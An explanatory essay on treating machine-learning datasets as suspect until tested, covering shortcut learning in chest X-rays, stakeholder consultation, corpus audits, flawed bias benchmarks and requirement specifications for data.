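# Treating training data as suspect until tested

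## Where the rule comes from and what it asks

Machine learning fits a computer program, called a model, to a dataset of examples instead of having someone write out the steps of a task by hand. Datasets often have properties that nobody intended, and models learn these too. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, by Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues at Google (2021), proposes several practices to counter this, including treating data as "guilty until proven innocent". Under this rule, a dataset is presumed unfit for a particular use until someone has tested it for that use. The phrase comes from structural engineering, where it applied to models of buildings and bridges.

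### Datasets, labels and unintended artifacts

A dataset is a collection of records used to train a model or to measure how well it works. A record might be an image, a sentence or a row of figures from a bank. Many datasets attach a label to each record, which is the answer the model should learn to give. Some process produced that label, and it may not be correct. In the big public collections of chest X-rays, software derives most labels from radiologists' written reports, and it can misread them. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report that finds nothing "to suggest pneumonia", which the software labelled as pneumonia because the word appeared in it.

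Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. This procedure does not distinguish patterns that belong to the task from patterns that reflect how the data was collected. An article in Communications of the ACM gives a harmless example from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, in which crabs tend to appear on dinner plates. A model trained on these photographs may well treat a plate as evidence of a crab. The pattern arises because people photograph their dinner, not because any single record is wrong.

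An unintended artifact is a property that a dataset's makers did not intend and that can mislead a model or harm people. The dinner plate is a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but has no valid connection with the task. Medical images contain many shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists surgical ink on photographs of skin, and chest drains and left-right markers on X-rays. It also lists cues that human experts cannot see, such as whatever allows a network to predict a patient's race from a scan.

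Other artifacts are simply bad records. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found a skull X-ray labeled with lung diseases in PadChest, a Spanish collection of about 160,000 chest X-rays. Private details about a person, stereotypes about a group and records an attacker has planted also count as artifacts, even when every label is correct.

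### An invented dataset of X-rays

Suppose a company wants a model that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays at any hospital. It collects 5,000 images from each of two hospitals. At hospital A, 4,000 of the images are labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1,000 at hospital B. Hospital A may take in sicker patients, or its doctors may diagnose pneumonia more readily.

A rule that ignores the lungs and labels every image from A sick and every image from B healthy would be right about 4,000 images from each hospital. It would score 80%, where guessing would score 50%. If the company sets aside a random tenth of the images as a test, the same imbalance holds in that tenth, so the rule scores about 80% there too. The rule gives no basis for classifying images from a third hospital. If hospital A later opens a screening clinic where one patient in five has pneumonia, the rule will label every patient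 there sick and be wrong about four in five.

A real dataset came close to this. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They scored models by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick case ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

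The same measure is 0.80 for the invented dataset. A random sick image comes from A with probability 0.8, and a random healthy one comes from B with probability 0.8, so ranking by hospital puts the pair in the right order with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Both images come from the same hospital with probability 0.32, and these ties count half, which adds 0.16.

A network trained on pooled images from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two sources combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. A good part of the pooled score therefore came from telling the two sources apart. The network reached 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, but this figure is rough because that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia. Another network correctly identified the source of NIH images 99.95% of the time. The metal token that technicians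 place in the corner of the picture helped, but most other regions of the image also revealed the source.

Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the imbalance while holding the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. With equal rates at both sources, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 in Indiana. A test on data from the training sources alone would have favored the network trained on the more imbalanced data, even though it did worse in Indiana.

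Newer models still carry this kind of information. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a simple classifier given only the models' internal representations of chest X-rays identified the scanner's manufacturer from 15 options with 85.7% accuracy, and the institution from 37 options with 46.6% accuracy.

### From bridges to data

The phrase comes from Irfan Alvi, who runs an engineering firm in Maryland. His one-page magazine column, *Engineering Models* (2013), condenses an argument made at greater length in his conference paper *Engineers Need to Get Real, But Can't* (2013). A bridge designer works with a model of the bridge, which may include equations for the loads, idealised materials and a computer simulation. Every such model leaves things out. Adding detail helps less than one would hope, because a more complex model has more places to go wrong.

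Alvi's other point, which matters more for data, is that engineers rarely get feedback on how well their model matched the finished structure. They build in extra strength as a safety factor, so a bridge can stand for decades even if its model was badly wrong. A long record of standing bridges is then weak evidence for the models, and it may breed overconfidence. Alvi therefore advises treating models as guilty until proven innocent, along with more mundane habits: writing down the assumptions and what the model omits, pushing its parameters to extreme values, having independent colleagues check it, and never using it as a black box.

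Hutchinson and colleagues argued that a dataset is an engineering model too. It represents a part of the world that its users cannot inspect directly, it keeps some features and drops others, and its makers built it for a purpose. The invented X-ray dataset keeps the pixels and a yes-or-no label but drops the doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray. Hutchinson and colleagues therefore took Alvi's recommendations and replaced the word "model" with "dataset".

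They suggested that the lack of feedback carries over as well. People stop noticing datasets once they are in place, as they do with infrastructure. A benchmark (a dataset on which researchers compare their algorithms) becomes a fixed standard. Credit goes to the algorithms, and few people have a reason to document the data or re-examine it. ImageNet dates from the late 2000s, and critics identified some of its problems only in 2019.

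The analogy with structural engineering is weaker than it looks in one respect. Alvi recommends that engineers run an equilibrium check, since the forces on a structure at rest must balance whatever the design. No comparable law exists for a collection of X-rays, and the list that Hutchinson and colleagues drew up for datasets has no such check. But the case for suspicion is stronger with data than with bridges, because no safety factor protects the patient when a model has learned features of the hospital instead of the lung. Reuse strengthens the case further. Alvi holds that a model's adequacy depends on its goal, and people constantly use datasets for purposes the makers never had in mind, so a dataset cleared for one purpose should still be treated as suspect for the next.

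### Bugs, blame and the four practices

The aim of the 2021 proposal was accountability, in the sense that somebody has to answer for harm. It built on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 described four barriers that computers put in the way. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, with Nissenbaum among them, restated the four for machine learning:

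- **Many hands:** so many people contribute to a system that nobody can tell whose action caused the harm.
- **"Bugs":** developers present errors as a natural hazard of software, so no error is anyone's fault.
- **The computer as scapegoat:** people blame the machine, which cannot bear blame.
- **Ownership without liability:** companies claim strong property rights in software and disclaim responsibility for the damage it does.

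Hutchinson and colleagues applied three of these to datasets and left liability aside. The barrier that Nissenbaum called "bugs" became "unintended artifacts".

The reasoning behind that barrier explains why testing is supposed to help. Nissenbaum holds that a person is to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it. An error that everyone regards as unavoidable involves no faulty action, so no one is to blame. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with 94% accuracy, whose developers can dismiss each missed tumour as part of the expected 6%. But once a tool exists that finds a certain kind of error, that error no longer seems unavoidable, and failing to use the tool starts to look like negligence. The same ought to hold for datasets. If an afternoon's work would have exposed the imbalance between hospitals A and B, the company can hardly excuse the imbalance as bad luck.

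Hutchinson and colleagues recommend four practices to guard against unintended artifacts. Dataset makers should consult diverse stakeholders, meaning people who commission, build, use or are affected by a dataset or a system trained on it. They should explicitly document what they intend the data to contain, because otherwise nobody can tell which of its properties are unintended. They should presume guilt, treating the data as suspect until it has been tested. They should also carry out adversarial testing, which means deliberately looking for ways that using the data could go wrong that the stated requirements don't cover.

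These practices depend on one another. A radiologist from hospital A might mention during consultation that the hospital's X-rays come mostly from intensive care. The team can turn that remark into a written requirement, such as equal rates of pneumonia at both hospitals, and then test the dataset against it. If nobody mentions the problem, adversarial testing is the last chance to catch it.

### Five stages and their documents

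To deal with the problem of many hands, Hutchinson and colleagues borrowed the stages of software development, gave each stage an owner and required a document from each.

| Stage | Document | Main questions |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements analysis | Requirements specification | Who needs the data, for which uses, and what properties must it have? |
| Design | Design document | Would an existing dataset do? If not, how will a new one meet the requirements, and at what cost? |
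| Implementation | Implementation diary | What did the collectors and labellers do, and why that way? |
| Testing | Testing report | Does the data meet its requirements, and is it safe to use? |
| Maintenance | Maintenance plan | Who corrects errors and outdated records, and how? |

The stages form a cycle. A team may return to the start because a vague test result shows that a requirement was vague, or because the world has changed. The paper provides templates for the requirements specification, the design document and the testing report. The four practices fall mostly in requirements analysis and testing, at the start and end of the collection work.

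### What the reversed burden changes

A dataset usually circulates freely until a critic shows that something is wrong with it. The critic is often an outsider who works without pay or access and may arrive ten years late. The presumption of guilt shifts the work of checking to the people who build the dataset and to anyone who adopts it for a new purpose, because old data has to be tested against new requirements. They must do this work before the data is used. Some of the evidence has to be gathered even earlier. For example, a team must keep proof that patients gave consent as it collects their images.

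The testing stage ends with a decision about whether to use the dataset at all. If datasets are presumed guilty, the natural reading is that one without a test report stays out of use for the purpose in question. Hutchinson and colleagues do not specify a sanction for a team that uses it anyway, or say how much evidence is enough to clear a dataset.

The presumption also changes what counts as evidence. By common practice, the company with the 10,000 X-rays would only need to report a high score on images it held back. Under the presumption, that score is weak evidence because the held-back images come from the same two hospitals as the training images. The company would have to show that the model separates sick from healthy patients within each hospital or, better, that it works at a third.

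A sensible expectation about the data is not enough reason to trust it either. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models trained on one dataset of chest X-rays lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers expected fewer shortcuts in a second dataset because all of its images came from one region. Models trained on the second dataset also did well on its test images but badly on images from elsewhere.

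Taken literally, the courtroom language sets an impossible standard, because a dataset can go wrong in indefinitely many ways and no finite set of tests can rule them all out. A test can only check for a specific flaw, such as the hospital predicting the diagnosis, so the presumption is only about as useful as the list of flaws being tested for. Testing also takes time and money, and applying the rule strictly would leave useful data idle while patients who might have benefited from it wait.

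The 2021 paper did not establish whether the trade is worth it. It argued from the similarities between datasets, software and engineering models. It did not compare a team that followed the four practices with one that did not, or count the artifacts caught or missed. It said the field needed more empirical evaluations of the costs and benefits of documenting data.

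## Consulting the people who know the data or are affected by it

Consultation can help at two stages. Before a dataset exists, the people who will use it or be affected by it can help decide what it should contain, and their requests go into the requirements specification. Once the dataset exists, people who know the subject can read through the records and point out problems. Someone who is good at one of these tasks isn't necessarily good at the other. For example, a patient may know exactly which groups a medical dataset should cover but not notice problems in the X-rays.

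### Whom to ask, and when

Hutchinson and colleagues bring in stakeholders first, during requirements analysis, and then subject experts during design. Keeping these stages separate stops the team from settling on a design before anyone has agreed on the purpose. Later stages include roles for the people who label the records and for anyone who wants to dispute them.

In the invented dataset of pneumonia X-rays, each of these people might know something different:

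| Whom to ask | What they might know | When the team can still act on it |
|---|---|---|
| People the model will serve | Which groups tend to get a late diagnosis | Requirements analysis |
| Patients in the images | Which uses they agreed to | Before collection starts |
| Radiologists | Hospital A takes most of its X-rays in intensive care | Design |
| Annotators | Which reports were too vague to label | During labeling |

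Annotators spend their days reading the data, but they are easy to overlook. *Making Data Work Count* (2023), a study of outsourced annotation in India, describes annotators who also check what models produce and fill in when a system breaks down. They have limited autonomy and fear losing their jobs, so a worker who thinks the labeling instructions are wrong has little reason to say so. If the labels later turn out to be biased, developers can blame the annotators' subjective judgment.

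Stakeholders need specific uses of the data to react to. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest describing each use by who makes the decisions, whom they affect, and what, where, when and why. The descriptions should also cover unintended uses. The pneumonia model is intended to help a radiologist choose which X-ray to read first, but an insurer might use it to set premiums, and patients would probably want to discuss that.

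Their needs will sometimes conflict. One patient group may want the dataset to record ethnicity so that someone can check whether the model works equally well for everyone, while another may want it to hold as little personal information as possible. Someone in authority can decide, usually by appealing to the greatest overall benefit, or the parties can negotiate until they agree. Hutchinson and colleagues note that requiring consensus may restrict the choice to Pareto-optimal solutions, in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Requiring consensus also gives every party a veto in practice. Whichever method the team uses, it should record both the disagreement and the outcome. Otherwise, a later team that finds no ethnicity field cannot tell whether someone forgot it or decided against it.

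These sessions can fail in common ways. Stakeholders may not communicate their needs, or may refuse to commit to them in writing. Different groups use different words for the same thing. The team may start collecting data before the discussion is over. Some stakeholders change the requirements to fit a dataset they already have. This is the worst case for an approach that treats data as suspect, because the dataset is then certain to pass a test based on those requirements.

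### Voting on requirements for health data

Some flaws are much easier to spot before data is collected than afterward. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm for allocating health care that used patients' past costs to estimate how much care they needed. Black patients had historically received too few resources, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. The cost figures in such a dataset could all be accurate, because the mistake is using cost as the label for need. Someone who knows which patients get treated and which don't could point this out before anyone collects the data.

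Alderman and colleagues ran STANDING Together, a two-year consultation on what health datasets should document and how developers should use them. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. The team drafted 30 recommendations from a review of existing standards and a survey of experts. It then ran a Delphi study, in which a panel votes and comments on a draft, the organizers revise it, and the panel votes again. A committee of 12 patients and members of the public met quarterly and advised on content and wording.

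The organizers supplemented the online survey with definitions, audio recordings of all the text and short videos on the technical concepts. The first round had 194 participants. The second had 106, who saw the old and new wording of each amended item. The third had 71 and covered a single item from a public consultation. Finally, 26 people met for two days in Birmingham, England, where they edited the items live on a projector screen before voting on each one.

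The voting rules made it harder to remove an item online than at the Birmingham meeting. Online, an item would be dropped only if at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude it, and no item reached that threshold. In Birmingham, an item needed 70% of the votes to stay in, and a vote was void if a tenth or more of the participants abstained. The 26 people at the meeting, three of whom represented the patient committee, considered 32 items and removed three, which were the only deletions. The online voters influenced the wording of the items more than the choice of items.

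The recommendations treat missing information about a dataset's limitations as itself a limitation, which is close to the presumption of guilt. However, the project provides evidence only about consulting people to set requirements, and it set them for a whole field rather than for one dataset. The team tested the drafts' usefulness on existing datasets for COVID-19, mammography and heart failure. But it had no developer-only panel for comparison, so it is unclear which items would have been missing without the patients. It also didn't compare datasets built under the recommendations with others.

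### Asking people what has harmed them

WinoQueer is a benchmark that tests whether language models favor stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people. Earlier bias benchmarks took their stereotypes from crowdworkers or volunteers from the general public, and some treated being queer as a single yes-or-no attribute. For *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) instead asked 295 English-speaking LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them. They reached these respondents through mailing lists, chat groups and social media, and defined harm broadly, from emotional discomfort to violence and lost jobs.

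The researchers read all the answers and extracted 182 phrases, such as "are sinful". They put each phrase into pairs of sentences that differ only in whom they describe, for example "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". The benchmark has 45,540 pairs. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns a higher probability to the sentence about LGBTQ+ people, so an unbiased model would score 50.

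The 20 models tested averaged 66.5, which means they preferred the sentence about LGBTQ+ people about twice as often as its counterpart. The average was 60.0 for sentences with the word "queer" and 75.9 for sentences about asexual people. A benchmark with a single attribute would not have shown that difference.

The survey determined what the benchmark had to contain. It did not show that outsiders would have missed these stereotypes, because nobody gave outsiders the same task and compared the two lists. The result also depends on who answered. Respondents were mostly American, with too many young people and too few Black, Hispanic and Native American participants. The benchmark omits any stereotype that none of the 295 respondents mentioned, so Felkner and colleagues warn that a low score does not mean a model is free of such stereotypes.

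The same project also tried to measure whether text from a community is better training data than text about it. An earlier paper, *Towards WinoQueer* (2022), had proposed this hypothesis as a testable version of the intuition that communities should take part in efforts to reduce discrimination against them. In 2023, Felkner and colleagues further trained 16 models on roughly 4.1 million sentences, either from US news articles on LGBTQ+ issues or from tweets on the same subject. The average score fell from 66.5 to 57.2 with the news and to 49.5 with the tweets.

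The average overstates the advantage of the tweets, because half of the models trained on them fell below 50. Those models now attached the stereotypes more often to straight or cisgender people, and in the average their errors cancel out those of the models that stayed above 50. Measured by average distance from 50, the models trained on tweets were off by 7.5 points and those trained on news by 9.2, which shrinks the gap from almost eight points to less than two.

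The researchers also selected tweets by hashtags and the bill numbers of anti-trans legislation, without checking who wrote them, and tweets differ from news articles in many ways besides authorship. The hypothesis may be right, but this evidence supports it only weakly. The hypothesis also concerns supplying data rather than setting requirements or finding faults.

### Handing the answers to a language model

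Turning survey answers into usable phrases is slow, and it is distressing because annotators from the community spend hours reading about hatred toward people like themselves. In *GPT is Not an Annotator*, Felkner, Thompson and May (2024) kept the survey but tested whether a language model could replace the annotators.

They surveyed 203 Jewish people about antisemitic stereotypes and built a second benchmark by hand. Then they gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo the answers from both surveys and asked it to extract the stereotypes. They prompted the model once for each stereotype a human had found in an answer, which made the task easier than it would be in practice.

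Of the phrases extracted from the LGBTQ+ survey, 38% were usable as they stood and another 22% only needed their grammar fixed. But 31% expressed a stereotype that did not appear in the answer, and 6% were the opposite of what the respondent had written. Among phrases from answers about lesbians, 29% were reversed. Some respondents had described being catcalled, and the model turned this into "Lesbians catcall others".

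The benchmarks built from these phrases were poor substitutes. A good substitute would rank language models much as the human-made version does. Scores on the human-made LGBTQ+ benchmark explained only 14% of the variation in scores on the GPT version, and the figure for the antisemitism benchmark was 73%.

GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations old, so its error rates are a poor guide to what a current model would do, but the way it failed is more instructive. It repeatedly added existing stereotypes, such as "are promiscuous" or "are greedy", that were not in the original answers. Someone who had not seen the survey would have found the output plausible. The benchmark therefore included what an outsider might guess, which the survey was meant to avoid. Measures of textual similarity did not easily catch the reversals either, because a reversed phrase shares most of its words with the correct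 one. A team that gives this step to a newer model should still have people check a sample of its output against the original answers.

### Reading a hundred lines in each language

The evidence on finding faults in existing data is more direct. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) audited five large public collections of web text that developers used to train translation systems and language models. Programs had sorted the text by language, and none of the collections' makers had checked individual sentences in many of the languages.

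The researchers recruited 51 volunteers from the field of language technology, who together were proficient in about 70 languages. The study covered 205 corpora, each consisting of one collection's text in one language. For each corpus, a volunteer read a random sample of up to 100 lines and marked each line as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all. In collections that pair sentences with translations, the volunteers also marked mistranslations.

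In 15 of the corpora, the sample contained no correct sentences, and in 87 corpora, fewer than half the sampled sentences were correct. Much of the "Hawaiian" in one collection was Twi, a language spoken mostly in Ghana. Another collection paired an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK with a Dutch one naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands, and translation software could learn from that pair. In a sixth collection, JW300, 48 of 417 language codes stood for sign languages, but the text under them was mostly English or Spanish.

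These faults had gone largely unreported because they were hard to see in the usual figures. In the mC4 collection, 93% of the text was correct when every sentence was counted equally, but only 72% when every language was. The first figure is higher partly because English makes up 36% of mC4 and its text was nearly perfect. Developers also tested their collections mainly on big languages.

A translation model trained on two of the audited collections and similar data tended to do better in languages where a larger share of the sentences was correct. Across 21 languages, the rank correlation was 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Multiplying that share by the size of the corpus gave a correlation of 0.73, slightly higher than the 0.66 for size alone.

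Software that identifies languages is an alternative to human readers. Kreutzer and colleagues tried it on CCAligned, one of the paired collections. On the noisy corpora, a modern classifier raised the median share of acceptable sentences from 14% to 44%, but it also discarded more than three quarters of the good ones, a serious loss for a language with little text to begin with.

Kreutzer and colleagues had people who were not proficient in the languages repeat some of the ratings. On CCAligned, these raters agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a sentence was correct and 66% of the time on its exact category. On OSCAR, a collection without translations, they agreed on the exact category 98% of the time. The researchers took this as strong evidence that good ratings do not require proficiency.

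The figure for CCAligned calls for more caution because, on average, only 29% of the sentences in its audited corpora were correct. If the corpora that two people rated were typical, a rater who rejected every sentence without reading it would have agreed with the experts 71% of the time. So non-speakers can spot a corpus full of product codes or the wrong alphabet, but there is little evidence that they can judge a translation. Kreutzer and colleagues also found that they had no category for text that is in the right language but unnatural, a fault that takes a fluent speaker to notice.

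A native speaker needed less than two minutes to check 100 well-formed English sentences, while an unfamiliar language could take up to two hours of investigation. But a sample of 100 lines reliably catches only common faults. If one line in ten is bad, a random sample of that size will almost certainly include a bad one. If one line in 100 is bad, the sample will miss the problem 37% of the time, and at one in 1,000, 90% of the time.

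### When experts come late or not at all

Many teams consult experts only after something has broken. Sambasivan and colleagues call this kind of delayed damage "data cascades", which *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) summarizes as undervalued data work leading to model failures downstream. Sambasivan's team interviewed 53 people who build AI systems for areas such as health care, farming and conservation in India, the United States and Africa. They found that 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and that a lack of subject expertise had played a part for 43%.

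One interviewee in India had built a model to predict where poachers would strike. After it went into use, the patrollers, who knew the area from experience, said that the predicted locations were wrong. Most past attacks turned out to be missing from the data, and held-out records would have had the same gap. Talking to the patrollers early on might have kept the project from sending scarce patrols to the wrong places.

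Experts who supply data sometimes need information too. Another team found that 25–30% of the recordings doctors made for the project were useless because they were shorter than ten minutes. Nobody had told the doctors why the length mattered. Nurses, farmers and rangers often collected data on top of their regular work and without adequate pay, and a few invented entries.

In *Building Better Datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 people who had made well-known datasets, out of 47 they contacted. The interviewees said there were no real guidelines for the problems they all faced, so they made up their own solutions. They found many faults by looking at the data. For example, the makers of WorldStrat, a set of satellite images, found black bars across some pictures, caused by a mismatch between two coordinate systems.

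Most participants in a video dataset of people assembling IKEA furniture were students from the researchers' own computer science department, and only a quarter of all participants were women. An existing program for detecting body posture performed worse on the women than on the men. The researchers suspected that clothing, including the headscarves some participants wore, was part of the reason. They knew about the imbalance but lacked the resources to correct it, so better advice alone would not have helped.

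Dataset creators often considered the people in their data last. Several heard about privacy problems only after release, when people complained or asked for their data to be removed. By then others may have copied the dataset or built new ones from it. A creator of YFCC, a huge collection of photos from Flickr, said the team had dealt with privacy only as a legal matter. YFCC later became the basis of MegaFace, a dataset that companies and police used to improve facial recognition. By contrast, one of the WorldStrat creators had earlier decided not to release images of refugee camps and destroyed villages in Darfur, because an armed group might have used them to find targets.

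Both sets of interviews rely on developers' own accounts of what went wrong. In hindsight, a developer whose model failed may blame a lack of expert input, and projects that consulted experts early and failed anyway would be harder to spot. Orr and Crawford did not interview annotators or the people whose data the creators had used.

A better test would give developers, subject experts and affected people the same dataset, with known flaws, and equal time to inspect it. Counting the flaws each group found would show how much the experts and affected people add. None of the studies described here did this. Kreutzer and colleagues' comparison of proficient and non-proficient readers comes closest, but all their readers were volunteers from language technology.

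### The charge of token participation

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) warns against "participation-washing", in which a project gains credibility from people's involvement but gives them little in return. It distinguishes participation as work, which should be recognized as work; participation as consultation, which has to fit the context; and participation as justice, which has to be genuine and long-term. The paper argues that these demands conflict with companies' desire to extract knowledge and reuse it at scale wherever they like.

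The projects above have a mixed record by this standard. STANDING Together paid the patient representatives for their time at the final meeting, and two members of the patient committee are among the paper's authors, but the people who voted online received nothing. *Quality at a Glance* relied on volunteers. Felkner and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that unfunded community projects may have to ask annotators to work for free, on material that can traumatize them. Deeper participation can therefore place a heavier burden on the people it is supposed to help, which complicates the demand for more of it.

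One reply is that people without power can still provide useful information. The volunteers who read the web text had no authority over the five collections, but they found the faults. A corpus labeled Hawaiian that consists of Twi is wrong no matter who points it out, and publishing the finding puts pressure on the corpus's makers.

This reply works less well for setting requirements. If a team asks patients what they want and then ignores the answer, the dataset contains no error that an outsider could discover. Power matters most here, and paying patients or making them authors does not give it to them. The written record of conflicts that Hutchinson and colleagues recommend would help a little by at least showing whose needs the team overruled and why, but the team would still make the decision.

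### Artifacts that no person can perceive

Consultation cannot directly reveal an artifact that nobody can see, such as the faint cues in X-rays from which networks infer a patient's race or hospital. Other artifacts exist only across many records. A doctor at hospital A may not know the rate of pneumonia at hospital B, so the imbalance appears only when someone combines the two datasets and counts the cases. Machine-learning researchers have also failed to foresee the side effects of training data by reading it.

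With newer kinds of data, there are fewer people to ask. The practitioner interviews in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* also cover synthetic data and model-generated labels and judgments. If one model wrote the records and another labeled them, there may be no annotator who remembers the difficult cases and no patient who knows what is missing. Subject experts can still read a sample, and affected people can say what the data should be used for.

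People can also suggest what to look for, even when they cannot see it themselves. If a radiographer mentions that intensive care uses a different scanner, the team can test for the scanner's effect even if nobody can recognize its images by eye. Similar reasoning shaped the design of the IKEA dataset, which was filmed in five environments, with different people assembling different furniture in each. The concern was that a model might recognize an action from the room instead of the person's movements. Because this possibility was considered before filming, nobody needed to find the shortcut in the finished videos.

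## Writing down the intended properties and testing against them

In the invented dataset of X-rays, 80% of the images from hospital A show pneumonia. Whether that is a fault depends on what the company wants. If the model will only run at hospital A, the images should match that hospital's patients, and 80% may be right. If the model has to work at any hospital, the same figure creates a shortcut. Nobody can tell from the images which kind of model the company wants, so nobody can call the 80% unintended until someone has written the intention down.

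The date of that document also matters, because a company that discovers the imbalance after a failed launch can say it intended the model only for hospitals with very sick patients, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise. Hutchinson and colleagues contrast deliberate planning with the "post hoc justifications" that sometimes follow hasty data collection.

### Fairness tests with no clear target

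Stereotype benchmarks show what can happen when a dataset's makers leave its purpose vague. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined four of them in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure how often a language model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to an alternative. WinoBias and Winogender measure whether software more accurately identifies whom "he" or "she" refers to when the person's job fits the stereotype for that gender.

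The paper's title comes from a StereoSet test meant to capture a racial stereotype. The test opens with "I really like Norweigan [sic] salmon". The model then has to choose between a sentence about an exchange student who stars in art shows and plays and one about an exchange student who stars on the football team. Norwegian is a nationality, not a race, and neither continuation follows from a sentence about fish, so it is hard to see what the model's choice would reveal about racial stereotypes.

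Four of the researchers read the tests and listed pitfalls. Then they checked random samples of 100 tests from the benchmarks, or all 120 for Winogender. The "basic errors" in this table are mistakes such as typos, missing words, or pairs of sentences that differ in two ways when they should differ in one.

| Benchmark | Tests with no pitfalls | Tests with no pitfalls except basic errors |
|---|---|---|
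| StereoSet, choosing a word within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, tests that need world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| WinoBias, tests that need only grammar | 38% | 48% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

At least 90% of the tests in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs had problems that proofreading would not have fixed. Many of the pairs do not capture a recognizable stereotype. For example, one item in CrowS-Pairs compares a bet on a Scottish horse with a bet on an American one.

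It is impossible to tell whether some other tests are faulty. Some StereoSet sentences about Eritrea describe the weather, and others describe the people. Blodgett and colleagues point out that either could be a reasonable subject, but it should be clear which one a benchmark covers. Some sentences reverse a stereotype, some only negate it, and some state a fact, such as that most people in Afghanistan are Muslim. A good model should assign high probability to true sentences, so a preference for one is not evidence of prejudice.

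The purpose also determines what counts as a good score. StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and the later WinoQueer benchmark treat 50% as ideal. Blodgett and colleagues object that some stereotypes are so demeaning that a model should assign them a low probability for any group. A model that readily described every group as sinful could still score 50%.

The two benchmarks limited to occupations had more sound tests, which fits the idea that a clear, narrow aim leads to better data. But researchers wrote those tests themselves, while crowdworkers supplied the text for the other two, so the narrow aim may not be the reason. The audit also counted a test as flawed even for a single typo, and it did not measure how much the pitfalls changed any model's score.

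### The requirements specification

Hutchinson and colleagues' template for a requirements specification starts with the owner's name and the problem that makes the data necessary. It has separate fields for intended and non-intended uses, with room to give reasons for the non-intended ones. The company would list "helping a radiologist choose which X-ray to read first" as an intended use and "setting insurance premiums" as a non-intended use. Another field holds two or three mock records, which can expose a misunderstanding early, for example if one person pictures an image with a yes-or-no label and another pictures one with the radiologist's full report. The team also records whom it consulted and how it resolved conflicts among them.

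The requirements come in groups. Creation requirements cover where the data comes from, and processing requirements cover who labels and filters it. Instance requirements describe what each record must contain and how many records there should be. Distributional requirements describe the collection as a whole, including which people should appear and in what numbers, so the imbalance between the hospitals is a distributional problem.

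Near the end, the template has a field for the consequences of using data that meets every requirement. It is useful because the requirements may be wrong, as with the algorithm that used past costs to estimate patients' need for care.

Equal rates of pneumonia at both hospitals would be a requirement, while discarding images until the rates match would be a design decision, which goes in a separate document. The templates' field for "unacceptable correlations" is in the design document, so a team that fills in only the specification is not prompted to consider correlations between hospital and diagnosis.

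*AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2024) offers the general rule that metadata should not correlate with whatever the model has to predict. Metadata here means information about how a record came about, such as the date, the operator and the temperature. The rule works well for hospitals and scanners, but a team can't apply it to every field, because X-ray files often include the patient's age, and pneumonia really is more common in old people.

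Egele and colleagues also advise collecting as much metadata as possible, because it can help identify bias. If the company does not store the hospital's name with each image, nobody can compare the two hospitals later.

### Four requirements for the X-rays

Requirements testing checks a dataset against its specification. Hutchinson and colleagues say that each test should ideally end in a pass or a fail, and that difficulty in achieving this may mean the requirement is unclear. "The images should be diverse" is too vague to fail, so it gives the people collecting the images nothing to work with. The company might write these four requirements instead:

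| Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every record has an image, a hospital and one label | Count the incomplete records; pass if there are none | 0 of 10,000: pass |
| Half the images show pneumonia | Pass if the share is between 48% and 52% | 50%: pass |
| Pneumonia is about equally common at each hospital | Pass if the two rates differ by at most 5 percentage points | 80% against 20%: fail |
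| Fewer than 5% of the labels are wrong | A radiologist rereads 200 random images; pass if at most 4 labels are wrong | 3 wrong: pass |

The hospitals contributed the same number of images, so the overall rate of pneumonia is the average of their rates, (80% + 20%) ÷ 2 = 50%. It would also be 50% if everyone at hospital A had pneumonia and nobody at hospital B did. A company that checked only the overall rate would conclude its data was balanced.

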